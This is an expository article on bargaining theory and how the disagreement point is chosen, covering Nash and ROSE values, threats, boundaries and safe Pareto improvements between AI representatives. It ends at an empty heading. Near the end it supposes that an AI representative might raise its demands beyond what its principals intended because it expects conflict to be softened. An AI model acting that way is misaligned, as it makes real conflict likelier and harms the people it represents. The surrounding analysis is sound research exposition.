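Π<sub>i</sub> (u<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>)<sup>p<sub>i</sub></sup>

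Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore propose choosing whichever disagreement point d leads to sensible verdicts. Their candidates include the worst outcome according to each theory, "doing nothing", and the random dictator point, which is a lottery that selects one theory to follow, each with a probability equal to the person's credence in it.

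Their example of a grant-maker shows a weakness of the worst-outcome point. The grant-maker gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The products in the table are calculated from the utilities in the example and omit the exponents, which don't affect the ranking when credences are equal.

| Proposal | All species | Humans only | Product without the rat research | Product with it |
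|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Migraine research that injects rats | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

With only the first three proposals, d is (10, 0) and the grant-maker funds the disease programme. Adding the rat research lowers d to (−50, 0), and the grant-maker funds cash transfers instead, even though neither theory ranks the research above the other proposals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the decision should be the same as if the research application had never arrived. They suggest removing any option that another option beats on one theory and at least matches on the other, then finding each theory's worst outcome among the remaining options. This keeps d at (10, 0), but it doesn't exclude every extreme option. A proposal worth −50 to the first theory and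 11 to the second would remain and lower d just as far.

The scope of the bargain matters too. In another of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also spend $1 million on either preventing human extinction or helping local homeless people. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, under which how she spends the money matters most, and common-sense morality, under which not killing matters most.

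If one bargain covers both choices, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point d, Jenny lets the two die and funds extinction prevention. Both theories value this at 9 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she holds a separate bargain for each choice, each ends in a fair coin toss, and the expected value is 0 for both theories. Separate bargains prevent each theory from conceding what it cares less about in return for what it cares more about. An AI that bargained afresh over every decision would miss the same trades, which is why John recommends a single bargain over all of people's values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's reply to this kind of idea is that nobody can analyse every decision at once, so a usable theory must give similar answers on smaller problems.

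The 2019 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one way of averaging moral theories' evaluations, weighted by credence. The published version leaves open which approach is better.

### Simulating an agreement

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI should approximate the agreement that the people affected by a decision would reach under ideal conditions. They suggest the Nash product of each person's gains over a "non-cooperative baseline" as a measure of the ideal. They also describe a contract as leaving each person better off than their best outside option.

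A farm's best outside option can differ from what it would actually get without an agreement. Suppose that if the talks fail, either farm could rent the same spare field and harvest 7 tonnes. Each then has a best outside option of 7, and no division of 12 tonnes gives both farms that much. But only one of them can rent the field, so at least one would get less than 7 tonnes without an agreement, and a deal might still be possible.

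The baseline also affects how much effort the AI should spend. Levine and colleagues want it to choose the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting the effort that method takes. Simulating a negotiation, for example, takes more effort than following a rule. Suppose a rule would give the farms (5.5, 5.5) and a simulation would find (6, 6). The simulation raises the product from 0.25 to 1 if gains are measured from the customary schedule of (5, 5), and from 30.25 to 36 if they are measured from (0, 0). If the simulation takes 2 more units of effort than the rule, it is worth running only when the baseline is (0, 0).

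A prompt from *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* instructs a language model to list everyone involved, list the possible actions, and simulate a negotiation between rational people seeking mutual benefit. The prompt doesn't specify what happens if they fail to agree, so the model has to assume a disagreement point. A user who sees only the final YES or NO can't tell which one it used.

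### A conflict with rational choice

Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that an arbitrator cannot reach the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by ranking all the options and choosing the best if the ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice between gambles. They describe the result as well known.

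For example, suppose the farms have one pump to allocate. Giving it to A is worth (1, 0), giving it to B is worth (0, 1), and without an agreement neither gets it. Both solutions select a fair coin toss, worth (0.5, 0.5), so the arbitrator must strictly prefer the toss to giving the pump to either farm. But under the axioms, the arbitrator must value the toss at the average of the two options, so it can't be better than both.

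Someone who cares about fair procedures may reject the axiom instead, since tossing a coin gives both farms a chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method also violates the axiom, which they don't consider an objection by itself. But they notice an odd consequence for a donor torn between two causes. If each theory counts every extra dollar to its cause as equally valuable, the method treats splitting the money as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

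Peitler and Schlag propose a rule that satisfies the axioms for any given set of acceptable options. It divides each party's gain over d by the largest gain that party could get from any outcome acceptable to everyone, then maximises the sum of these fractions. If P and Q are the only alternatives to d in the earlier example, P scores 2/4 + 10/10 = 1.5 relative to the status quo and Q scores 4/4 + 6/10 = 1.6, so the rule picks Q. Relative to the worst outcome, P scores about 2.00 and Q about 1.67, so changing d still reverses the choice.

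## Threats that move the disagreement point

The parties to a negotiation can change the disagreement point before the talks begin. Suppose the two farms bargain over 12 tonnes from the customary schedule of (5, 5), which gives them 6 tonnes each. Now suppose that, before the talks, farm A commits to breaching an embankment if they fail. The breach would reduce A's fallback by 1 tonne and B's by 3, so the disagreement point becomes (4, 2) and the split becomes (7, 5). If B accepts, A gains a tonne without breaching the embankment.

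When an agreement divides the surplus equally, A's share depends on the fallbacks only through the difference d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>. A threat that would lower A's fallback by c and B's by k changes A's share by (k − c)/2, so A gains whenever the threat would hurt B more than A. If B responds by committing to an act that would lower its own fallback by 1 tonne and A's by 2, the fallbacks fall to (2, 1) and the split becomes (6.5, 5.5). A still gets half a tonne more than before either threat, but if talks failed, the farms would now have 3 tonnes between them instead of 10.

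The condition changes if the parties can't transfer utility one for one. Suppose that, near the Nash solution, A can sacrifice 1 unit of utility to give B 2. A small threat then helps A only if carrying it out would reduce B's utility by more than twice as much as it would reduce A's.

A also has to be able to commit to its threat, because once B has refused, the breach would only make A lose another tonne. Some people do carry out such threats. *Bargaining and Destructive Power* gives the example of a terrorist who kills a hostage when a deadline passes.

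### Nash's threat game and the CoCo value

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to situations where threats matter. Each player first chooses a threat, which may involve chance. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and Nash's earlier solution then determines the agreement. The players choose their threats with that agreement in mind.

The calculation is simplest when players can pay each other and value every dollar equally. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that all the major bargaining solutions then agree. They call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. If U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub> are the players' payoffs, every game is the sum of two simpler ones:

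(U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub>) = ((U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub>)/2, (U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub>)/2) + ((U<sub>1</sub> − U<sub>2</sub>)/2, (U<sub>2</sub> − U<sub>1</sub>)/2)

In the first game, both players receive the same payoff, and in the second, one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player's CoCo value is the highest payoff possible in the first game plus the payoff that player can guarantee in the second.

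In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors can each go to an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they go to the same place, they share its customers equally. The table lists vendor 1's profit first.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

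Without an agreement, both go to the beach, because each earns more there whatever the other does. Vendor 1 makes $300 and vendor 2 makes $100. Together they would make $680 instead of $400 if vendor 1 had the beach to itself, so the first game is worth 340 to each. In the second game, both again choose the beach, where half the difference in profits is (300 − 100)/2 = 100. The CoCo value is therefore (340 + 100, 340 − 100) = (440, 240). To reach it, vendor 2 goes to the airport and vendor 1 pays it $160. Each vendor ends up $140 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

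Kalai and Kalai prove that this is the only value that satisfies five conditions. The players' values must add up to the largest possible total. A player who earns more than the other in every cell must have the higher value. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's value. Adding a strategy that mixes two existing ones must not change either value. Giving a player another strategy must not lower that player's value.

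Osborne and Pitchik, in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, note that Nash's threat solution gives a unique outcome, but object that it isn't based on a well-formulated account of how players act without cooperating. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, offer a firmer foundation by developing Nash's suggestion about which equilibrium players would select. They also extend the analysis to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing a threat is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off game.

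### Threats that depend on the other side giving in

In the vendors' game, the threats happen to be what both vendors would do anyway, but in the earlier ditch example they are not. The harvests there, in tonnes, are (8, 2) if only A digs, (2, 8) if only B digs, (5, 5) if neither digs and (1, 1) if both do. Digging improves each farm's harvest relative to the other's by 6 tonnes, whatever the other farm does. Both therefore threaten to dig, and the disagreement point is (1, 1).

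The agreement is a reasonable (6, 6), but neither farm would want to carry out its threat. If B dug, A would do better to leave its land alone and harvest 2 tonnes. A threatens to dig only because the threat affects the agreement. If talks sometimes failed, both farms would wish they had chosen a different fallback.

Under the CoCo value, players also gain by finding new ways to hurt each other. Suppose vendor 2 acquires a device that can destroy $200 of vendor 1's takings at no cost, wherever they are. Vendor 2's CoCo value rises by half the damage, and the division becomes (340, 340), even though vendor 2 never uses the device.

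This happens because of the condition that an extra strategy must never hurt the player who receives it. Kalai and Kalai defend the condition by arguing that an arbiter should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, is a counterexample. If one car has no steering wheel through no fault of its driver, a sensible opponent swerves. If the car has a wheel, the opponent can reasonably ask that driver to swerve half the time, so the extra option makes that driver worse off.

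One defence of the CoCo value is that its most objectionable results come from leaving relevant facts out of the description of the game. If the players care about each other, their utilities already include this. If they think threats are wrong, this may be because their society has already agreed not to make them. But if the value depends on such an agreement, it doesn't explain how two strangers should reach one.

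Another option is to set the disagreement point at what would actually happen if talks failed. Any agreement that both parties prefer to that point then leaves them better off than they would be without one. But parties who always agree never observe a failure, so they could base the disagreement point on experience only if talks occasionally broke down. This option also excludes bluffs, but not threats that would be carried out. If a driver always goes straight when talks fail, a crash is the realistic disagreement point, and the driver may have adopted that policy because opponents give way to it.

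Requiring the fallback to be an equilibrium, where neither party wants to change its action given what the other is doing, does not always settle the disagreement point or stop a party from moving it. The ditch game has several equilibria. The farms could agree to toss a fair coin if talks fail and let the winner dig, which gives an average fallback of (5, 5). Neither would want to disobey the coin, so this is a correlated equilibrium, one in which the parties act on a shared random signal. But they would obey a weighted coin too, so they would still have to agree on the weights. A could also put a manager in charge who would dig in any case. B would then leave its land alone, and the only equilibrium would give (8, 2).

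### The ROSE value

The ROSE value, proposed in 2022, is an attempt to keep the merits of the CoCo value without rewarding threats so generously. The letters stand for random-order surplus extraction. One player moves first and assumes that the other will simply maximise its own payoff in response. The first player may pay the second to do something better for the pair, but pays no more than necessary. The most that player 1 can keep in this way is

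S<sub>1</sub> = max<sub>x</sub> [max<sub>y</sub> (U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub>) − max<sub>y</sub> U<sub>2</sub>]

where x is player 1's strategy and y is player 2's response. The second player then guarantees the first player this amount in exchange for the best joint plan, and keeps the rest. S<sub>2</sub> has the same definition with the roles reversed. If M is the largest possible total, averaging over the two orders gives player 1

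M/2 + (S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>2</sub>)/2

and player 2 the remainder of M.

If vendor 1 moves first, it goes to the beach. Vendor 2 would earn $100 there and $80 at the airport, so vendor 1 pays it $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If vendor 2 moves first, it also goes to the beach, where vendor 1 would join it and earn $300. Vendor 2 can instead pay vendor 1 $60 to go to the airport and keep $140. Vendor 1 then offers to guarantee vendor 2 that $140 in exchange for having the beach to itself, and keeps $540. Averaged over the two orders, vendor 1 gets $560 and vendor 2 gets $120.

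Even without threats, this division of the gains is far from equal. Vendor 1 gets $260 more than if both went to the beach, and vendor 2 gets $20 more. The table shows how the two values change when vendor 2 acquires a weapon that costs nothing to use.

| What vendor 2 can destroy | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (440, 240) | (560, 120) |
| $200 of vendor 1's takings, wherever both go | (340, 340) | (560, 120) |
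| All of vendor 1's takings, but only if both go to the beach | (360, 320) | (530, 150) |

In the second row, using the weapon reduces both the best joint total and vendor 1's best independent payoff by $200. The surplus that vendor 2 can extract stays the same, so under the ROSE value it gains nothing from this kind of threat, however large the damage.

The weapon in the third row changes vendor 1's best response. When vendor 2 moves first and goes to the beach, vendor 1 now prefers earning $240 at the airport to losing everything at the beach. Vendor 2 no longer has to pay vendor 1 to stay away, so it keeps $200 instead of $140. Averaged over the two orders of moving, the threat is worth $30 to vendor 2. Threatening worse damage would add nothing, because $200 is the most vendor 2 can earn without a payment from vendor 1. Conditional threats are therefore still profitable, but the profit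 depends on how much the threatener can earn if the threat works, not directly on how much damage it would do.

The breach of the embankment is a conditional threat too, because it happens only if B refuses. When the farms bargain over how to divide a fixed crop, the ROSE value is the midpoint between two divisions, each giving one farm the most it could demand without pushing the other below its fallback. With fallbacks of (4, 2), A could demand 10 tonnes, which gives (10, 2), and B could demand 8, which gives (4, 8). The midpoint is (7, 5), so A's threat is as effective as before.

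More extreme threats do fail under ROSE. Suppose the fallbacks are already (0, 0), and A threatens to burn down B's barn, which would lower the fallbacks to (−1, −10). If the farms can divide the crop but can't make other payments, Nash's solution moves from (6, 6) to (10.5, 1.5). The ROSE value stays at (6, 6), because each farm could already demand the whole crop and can't demand more when the fallbacks get worse.

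Some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, which leaves the parties to negotiate over which one to use. A more troubling problem arises even without weapons. Bob has baked a loaf of bread from $1 of ingredients, and he can give it to Alice or throw it away. The loaf is worth $5 to her and nothing to him. The ROSE value gives Bob only a cent, less than his ingredients cost, because a cent is enough to make him prefer handing the loaf over to throwing it away. The CoCo value would set the price at $2.50.

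Bob can protect himself by phoning Alice before he bakes, when he can still decline, so she has to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the bread, she can promise $2.02, paid only if she does. But Bob's expected profit is still only a cent, and Alice gets nearly all of the benefit. The ROSE value treats "pay me or I'll throw the bread away" much like "pay me or I'll hurt you", since Bob gains nothing by carrying out either threat. It therefore takes bargaining power away from people who threaten to withhold a benefit as well as from people who threaten harm.

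### Turning down free resources

A party can also gain by keeping the other side's fallback low. Suppose the farms bargain from (2, 2) and divide their 12 tonnes equally. A neighbour offers them free use of two pumps, which would raise the fallbacks to (3, 6) but would not increase the harvest under an agreement. A's share would fall from 6 tonnes to 4.5, so A has a reason to refuse the offer, although the pumps would leave both farms better off if talks failed. Under an equal division of the surplus, A's share falls whenever a resource adds more to B's fallback than it adds to A's fallback and the joint harvest combined.

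Other bargaining rules can give someone a reason to refuse a resource that also enlarges the total. *Gains from trade* proposes a rule meant to reflect each party's power. It sets each party's utility at 0 for the default and at 1 for what that party would get if it controlled all the other party's decisions. The parties then choose the outcome with the highest sum of these utilities.

A discussion of the post points out that, oddly, the rule can lead someone to refuse a gift that would make both parties richer before they bargain. Suppose Alice has 10 units of a resource, Carol has 9, and each cares only about her own final amount. Alice could gain at most Carol's 9 units, so each unit counts for 1/9 on her scale. Carol could gain 10, so each counts for 1/10 on hers. The rule maximizes the sum of these scaled gains, so Alice gets all 19 units. If someone offers Alice 3 more units and Carol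 5 more before they bargain, Alice refuses, because Carol would then have 14 to Alice's 13 and the rule would give everything to Carol.

One remedy is to allow only agreements that leave neither party below the default. This prevents either party from taking everything, but *Gains from trade* argues for the original rule when parties don't know whom they will meet, on the grounds that their gains from some deals should exceed their losses from others. Another remedy is to fix the default before anyone makes the offer, which treats Alice's decision to accept or refuse the gift as part of the bargain.

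Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that fixing the default doesn't stop parties from gaining by lying about what they want. According to *Lying in negotiations*, a liar who knows an honest opponent's true utility can choose any outcome that the disagreement point allows. With fallbacks of (5, 5) and 12 tonnes to divide, B could lie to get up to 7 tonnes, leaving A with 5. A secure disagreement point therefore limits what an honest party can lose but doesn't protect its share of the surplus.

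### Can we tell a threat from an offer?

If we could identify threats, we could leave them out when calculating the disagreement point. *Gains from trade* suggests that the default separates threats from offers. People want others to be able to make credible offers but not credible threats, because threats worsen the default. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* uses Jon Hovi's definition, in which someone who makes a threat signals an intention to hurt a person who doesn't comply. Both definitions presuppose a baseline, since what counts as hurting someone also depends on a default action.

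Nozick's example of a slave owner who proposes to skip a beating if the slave does a task shows why choosing a baseline is difficult. The proposal is a threat only by the moral baseline, and it is unclear whether a non-moral test could classify it the same way.

Game theorists sometimes define a threat as a stated plan to respond to another party's action in a way that hurts both parties. This definition correctly includes A's plan to breach the embankment. But it also includes a shopkeeper who refuses to sell at a low price that would still be profitable, and it leaves out a gunman who would enjoy pulling the trigger.

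We could instead ask whether someone would do the same thing if it couldn't influence the other party. A would not breach the embankment if B had no way of responding, so the breach is a threat. The slave owner doesn't count as making a threat, because the beatings would continue anyway. Bob has no preference between throwing the bread away and giving it to Alice, so the test can't classify his refusal. The test distinguishes acts meant to influence someone from acts people would choose regardless, but the slave owner's case shows that this isn't the distinction that matters morally.

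B might try to discourage threats by sometimes refusing unfair demands, which doesn't require defining a threat. Suppose A demands 7 tonnes and will breach the embankment if B refuses. If B accepts with probability p, A expects 7p + 4(1 − p) tonnes, which is less than its fair share of 6 when p is below 2/3. B can therefore make the threat unprofitable by accepting slightly less than two-thirds of the time. If A makes the threat anyway, B expects about 4 tonnes instead of the 5 it would get by giving in, so the policy is worthwhile only if it deters enough threats. B also still needs a baseline to decide that 6 tonnes is A's fair share.

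Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using boundaries to choose the disagreement point. A boundary separates the inside of a person, company or country from the outside, as skin or a national border does. The disagreement point is the outcome if talks fail and each party keeps to its own side. A can't lower B's fallback by threatening to burn B's barn, because burning it would cross B's boundary. But Bob can throw his own bread away without crossing Alice's boundary, so he keeps his bargaining power.

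This fits many ordinary judgements better than the ROSE value does, and it seems to require less moral theory than a full list of rights. But the river flows through both farms, so A can leave B's fields dry by taking water on its own land. Physical facts alone don't settle whether B's boundary includes the water that would have reached it, a problem close to the difficulty with Gauthier's proviso.

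People also cross boundaries when they disagree badly enough. We can model this as a series of negotiations in which the parties respect fewer boundaries each time they fail to agree. The realistic fallback for the first negotiation is then the expected result of the second, so a party that expects to do well in an open fight has more leverage from the start.

### When an agreement becomes the next status quo

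Farms that share a river negotiate every year, and a concession in one year can weaken a party's position in the next. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies a game in which two players divide one unit of a perishable good in every period. Each player can stay flexible or pay a small cost c to commit to demanding between half and all of the good. If both commit to incompatible demands, the good is destroyed. If only one commits, it gets its demand and the other gets the rest. If both stay flexible, they divide the good according to the status quo, the division from the last period without a conflict.

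Suppose first that the status quo changes for reasons outside the players' control. A player gains nothing by committing to its existing share or less, because staying flexible carries no penalty. Pei proves that in every equilibrium of the type he considers, players who commit always demand everything. The players' average payoffs add up to at most 1, although they could do better by sharing. For example, if each player's utility is the square root of its share, an equal division gives a total of about 1.41.

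The result changes when each agreement sets the next status quo. For patient players with a low cost of commitment, Pei constructs equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. A player who stays flexible saves the cost of commitment but risks getting nothing if the other demands everything. That zero share would then become the status quo, and in these equilibria the player could expect nothing from then on. Neither player gains by demanding everything when the other has committed to half, as is usually the case, because the demand would destroy the good.

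With the square-root utility, a commitment cost of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and an equal division as the status quo, each player commits to half about 97.6% of the time, stays flexible 2.4% of the time, and demands everything about once in 7,000 periods.

These equilibria don't require the players to punish each other by destroying much of the good, even after an unexpected move. They can also start from an unequal status quo, as long as both players have something. But Pei proves only that such equilibria exist, and the same game also has wasteful ones. Even in the fair equilibria, once one player has conceded everything, the other's expected payoff stays close to that of having the whole good in every period.

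## Guarantees that no party does worse than the default

Even parties who want to avoid conflict may not agree on a disagreement point, because they expect, or claim to expect, different outcomes if talks fail. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties play a game so that none ends up worse off than under the original play, whatever that would have been. They therefore don't need to agree on a disagreement point. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a forerunner of the idea in unpublished work in 2016.

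*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers principals who delegate a game to representatives, which could be people or AI systems. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or hold back, and can send either soldiers or only its leader. Soldiers always beat an unarmed rival, so by default both countries send soldiers. If both then demand the desert, they go to war, and each receives a payoff of −3.

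The countries can avoid the war by instead telling their representatives to send no soldiers and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as worth −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country.

| What the representatives do | Payoffs by default, with soldiers | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | (−3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Only Aliceland demands it | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
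| Only Bobbesia demands it | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Neither demands it | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each country's new instructions apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, its representative uses soldiers to demand the desert, so neither country can gain by sending an army against an unarmed rival.

In every row, the new outcome is at least as good for both countries as the old one, so nobody has to estimate the chance of war. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the representatives would never have fought, the countries lose nothing.

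### When representatives play the new game differently

This reasoning depends on the representatives making the same demands under both sets of instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a link between two games an outcome correspondence, and they derive it from two assumptions. First, representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and removing such an action doesn't affect their play. Second, once no such actions remain, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's utility.

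The false value of −3 is essential. If the representatives used the true value of 1, demanding the desert would be better than holding back, regardless of what the other side did, so both would always demand it and the result would be (1, 1). If Bobbesia would have held back by default, Aliceland would then get 1 instead of 2, so the change would no longer be safe.

In a simpler example, two parties' representatives reach an agreement with probability 0.9, and the agreement is worth 5 to each party on average. If they fail to agree, they fight, and each party loses 10. Each party's expected payoff is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. If the parties replace the fight with a harmless outcome worth 0 and nothing else changes, the expected payoff rises to 4.5.

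Suppose the milder conflict makes both representatives bolder, so they clash with probability q. Each party then expects 5(1 − q). At q = 0.3 this equals the original 3.5, and at any higher q both parties are worse off than before. One party can also lose without any increase in conflict. If only one representative becomes bolder and the average agreement shifts from (5, 5) to (7, 3), the other party expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is less than 3.5.

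A contract can guard against this by paying human representatives the same for the harmless outcome as for a fight. An AI that shares its principal's real values would need some other reason to keep bargaining as if it could lose 10.

The correspondence can also fail when two games have the same payoffs but are described differently. People often coordinate on whichever option stands out, which can depend on what the options are called. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that any context that affects play belongs in the description of the game. This protects the assumption but makes it apply to fewer pairs of games. They also note that in Chicken, drivers win admiration because they risk a crash, so making the crash harmless might change the other payoffs too.

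Oesterheld and Conitzer show that their two assumptions are consistent by imagining representatives who look up every game in a book with one page for each payoff structure. Such representatives would play games with matching payoff structures the same way, as one of the assumptions requires, but trained AI systems may not. A language model would violate this assumption if its choices depended on whether a prompt said "war" or "dispute" when the payoffs were identical.

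### What safety rules out, and what payments add

Requiring that no party does worse than the default in any possible outcome rules out some agreements that are better for everyone on average. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, suppose the default is (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, so each player averages 2. Both players could get 3 for certain, but no safe improvement can give them this, because the first player would get 3 instead of 4 whenever the default would have been (4, 0).

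Payments make more improvements possible. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use token games, in which players first commit to act and pay each other according to what they will write down, then write down choices that have no effect by themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), as its subtitle indicates, relies on commitments that others can verify afterwards. Checking whether someone made a payment is easier than checking what a representative privately values. The paper still assumes that players treat matching games alike.

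In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, a token game replaces each payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. A crash improves from −9 to −2 for each driver, a payoff of 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and the highest payoff stays at 5. This rescaling leaves the drivers' preferences unchanged, so they have no strategic reason to choose differently. The extra utility comes from an option the second driver would never choose alone. If that driver uses it to concede, the payoffs are (8, 0), and a payment of 3 from the first driver changes them to (5, 3).

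Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. These calculations assume that the correspondence holds and don't test whether real players would behave that way.

In a symmetric version of Chicken, every outcome except a crash already has a total payoff of 6, so payments between the drivers can't help. The drivers can instead sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both write "dare". In that case they avoid the crash, but the payment leaves them as badly off as a crash would. If the outsider expects each to dare with probability 1/6, the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers keep this price whatever happens, so they gain for certain and only the outsider has to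 estimate the default. But they could raise the price by first committing to dare more often, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the drivers make no such commitments before the sale.

### Renegotiation between programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer's countries don't assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers players who do assign such probabilities, which may be mistaken, and who maximise expected utility. Each player submits a computer program, and the programs can read each other's code before acting.

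In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth (3, 1), slot 2 is worth (1, 3) and slot 3 is worth (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose the first assistant's default program always insists on slot 1, and the second's always insists on slot 2. They can avoid missing each other by wrapping these defaults in renegotiation programs, which work as follows:

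1. Each program checks whether the other one also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If both renegotiate, each works out what the two defaults would do against each other. Here, the principals wouldn't meet.
3. Each program has a rule that replaces a bad outcome with one that is at least as good for both players. The programs compare the replacements their rules give.
4. If the replacements match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise they do what their defaults would have done.

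If both rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. If the replacements differ, a player loses nothing by adding renegotiation, because its program then acts as it would have anyway. This argument requires the player to be certain that other programs won't punish its willingness to renegotiate.

### Choosing among improvements

If the first program's rule replaces a missed meeting with slot 1 and the second's replaces it with slot 2, the assistants still fail to meet. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem. They suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the others demand, since in many cases even the least favourable one is better than conflict. But others then have no reason to offer that player more.

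DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require a player to accept every demand. Each program specifies a set of acceptable replacements, and this set can depend on the other program's rule for choosing its set. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

The solution uses the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the payoff of its least preferred efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. The first player least prefers slot 2, and the second least prefers slot 1. Each player's payoff from its least preferred slot is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1).

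Suppose the first program accepts anything from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the second accepts anything from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Both sets include (1, 1), so the players get at least that much without having agreed on a compromise in advance. Accepting (1, 1) doesn't reward the second player for refusing slot 1, because that player would have got a payoff of 1 by conceding.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no player loses by extending its set in this way if players believe others won't respond by bargaining harder. Players who extend their sets whenever they don't lose by it then get at least the Pareto meet minimum.

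In general, no better bound holds. Suppose the first player could also offer a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player. With probability p, the other player is flexible and would accept either slot 1 or the toss. Otherwise the other player is firm and would accept the toss or (1, 1), but not slot 1. If the shared rule picks the toss whenever both sides accept it, the first player gets 2 by offering it. Without offering it, the first player gets 3 against a flexible player and 1 against a firm one, an average of 1 + 2p, which is more than 2 if p is above 1/2. If each player thinks the other is more likely than not to be flexible, neither offers the toss and both get 1. A program could offer the toss only to firm players, but then flexible players would have a reason to become firm.

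The bound is useful only when conflict is worse than giving in completely. If the two representatives in the earlier example are dividing 10 units, each party's least preferred efficient outcome is getting none of them. The bound then replaces the fight worth −10 with an outcome worth 0. If the river farms return to the customary schedule when talks fail, they harvest 5 tonnes each, so a guarantee of at least 0 tonnes doesn't help them.

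The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its 2026 research agenda that the set-based program needs reworking. The program offers its fallback to anyone who renegotiates, including someone who bargains harder because the fallback exists. In the meeting example, a second player who insists on slot 2 and fails now gets 1 instead of 0, so insisting is less risky. The proof still holds under its stated assumptions, but the belief that others won't bargain harder is now more difficult to justify. The likely fix is to withhold the fallback from players who bargain harder, though the Center hasn't yet formally confirmed that this works.

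### Three meanings of "default"

A scheme can be safe by one definition of the default and bring no benefit by another. Suppose the two representatives learn that their parties will replace any fight with a harmless outcome. They become bolder and clash 30% of the time, so each party gets 3.5 on average. The table compares this with three possible defaults. The second default assumes that the representatives soften their demands somewhat if a party rejects the scheme, because a fight would then be real.

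| Default | Chance of a fight | Expected payoff by default | Gain from the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same demands, without the scheme | 30% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Play if a party rejects the scheme | 20% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Play before anyone knew of the scheme | 10% | 3.5 | 0 |

The formal guarantee covers the first row. It is a comparison of the parties' results with and without the scheme, with their original strategies held fixed, so it still holds if the prospect of the scheme has already made those strategies more aggressive.

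The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two conditions that would limit this effect. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme, so joining can't weaken the other side's bargaining position. Under foreknowledge independence, an agent makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. This second condition comes close to the default in the last row. If both representatives satisfied it, they would presumably keep their old demands, so fights would stay at 10% and each party would expect 4.5.

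An agent can meet the first condition and violate the second. It might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side joins the scheme, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would refuse. With the demand fixed at 60%, the other side still gains by joining, but it might have preferred that nobody had thought of the scheme.

The Center hasn't settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. One argument for requiring it is that other parties may refuse to join the scheme. If they refuse, an AI that raised its demands because it expected the scheme to soften any conflict would make real conflict more likely.

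### Can a party worsen the default in advance?

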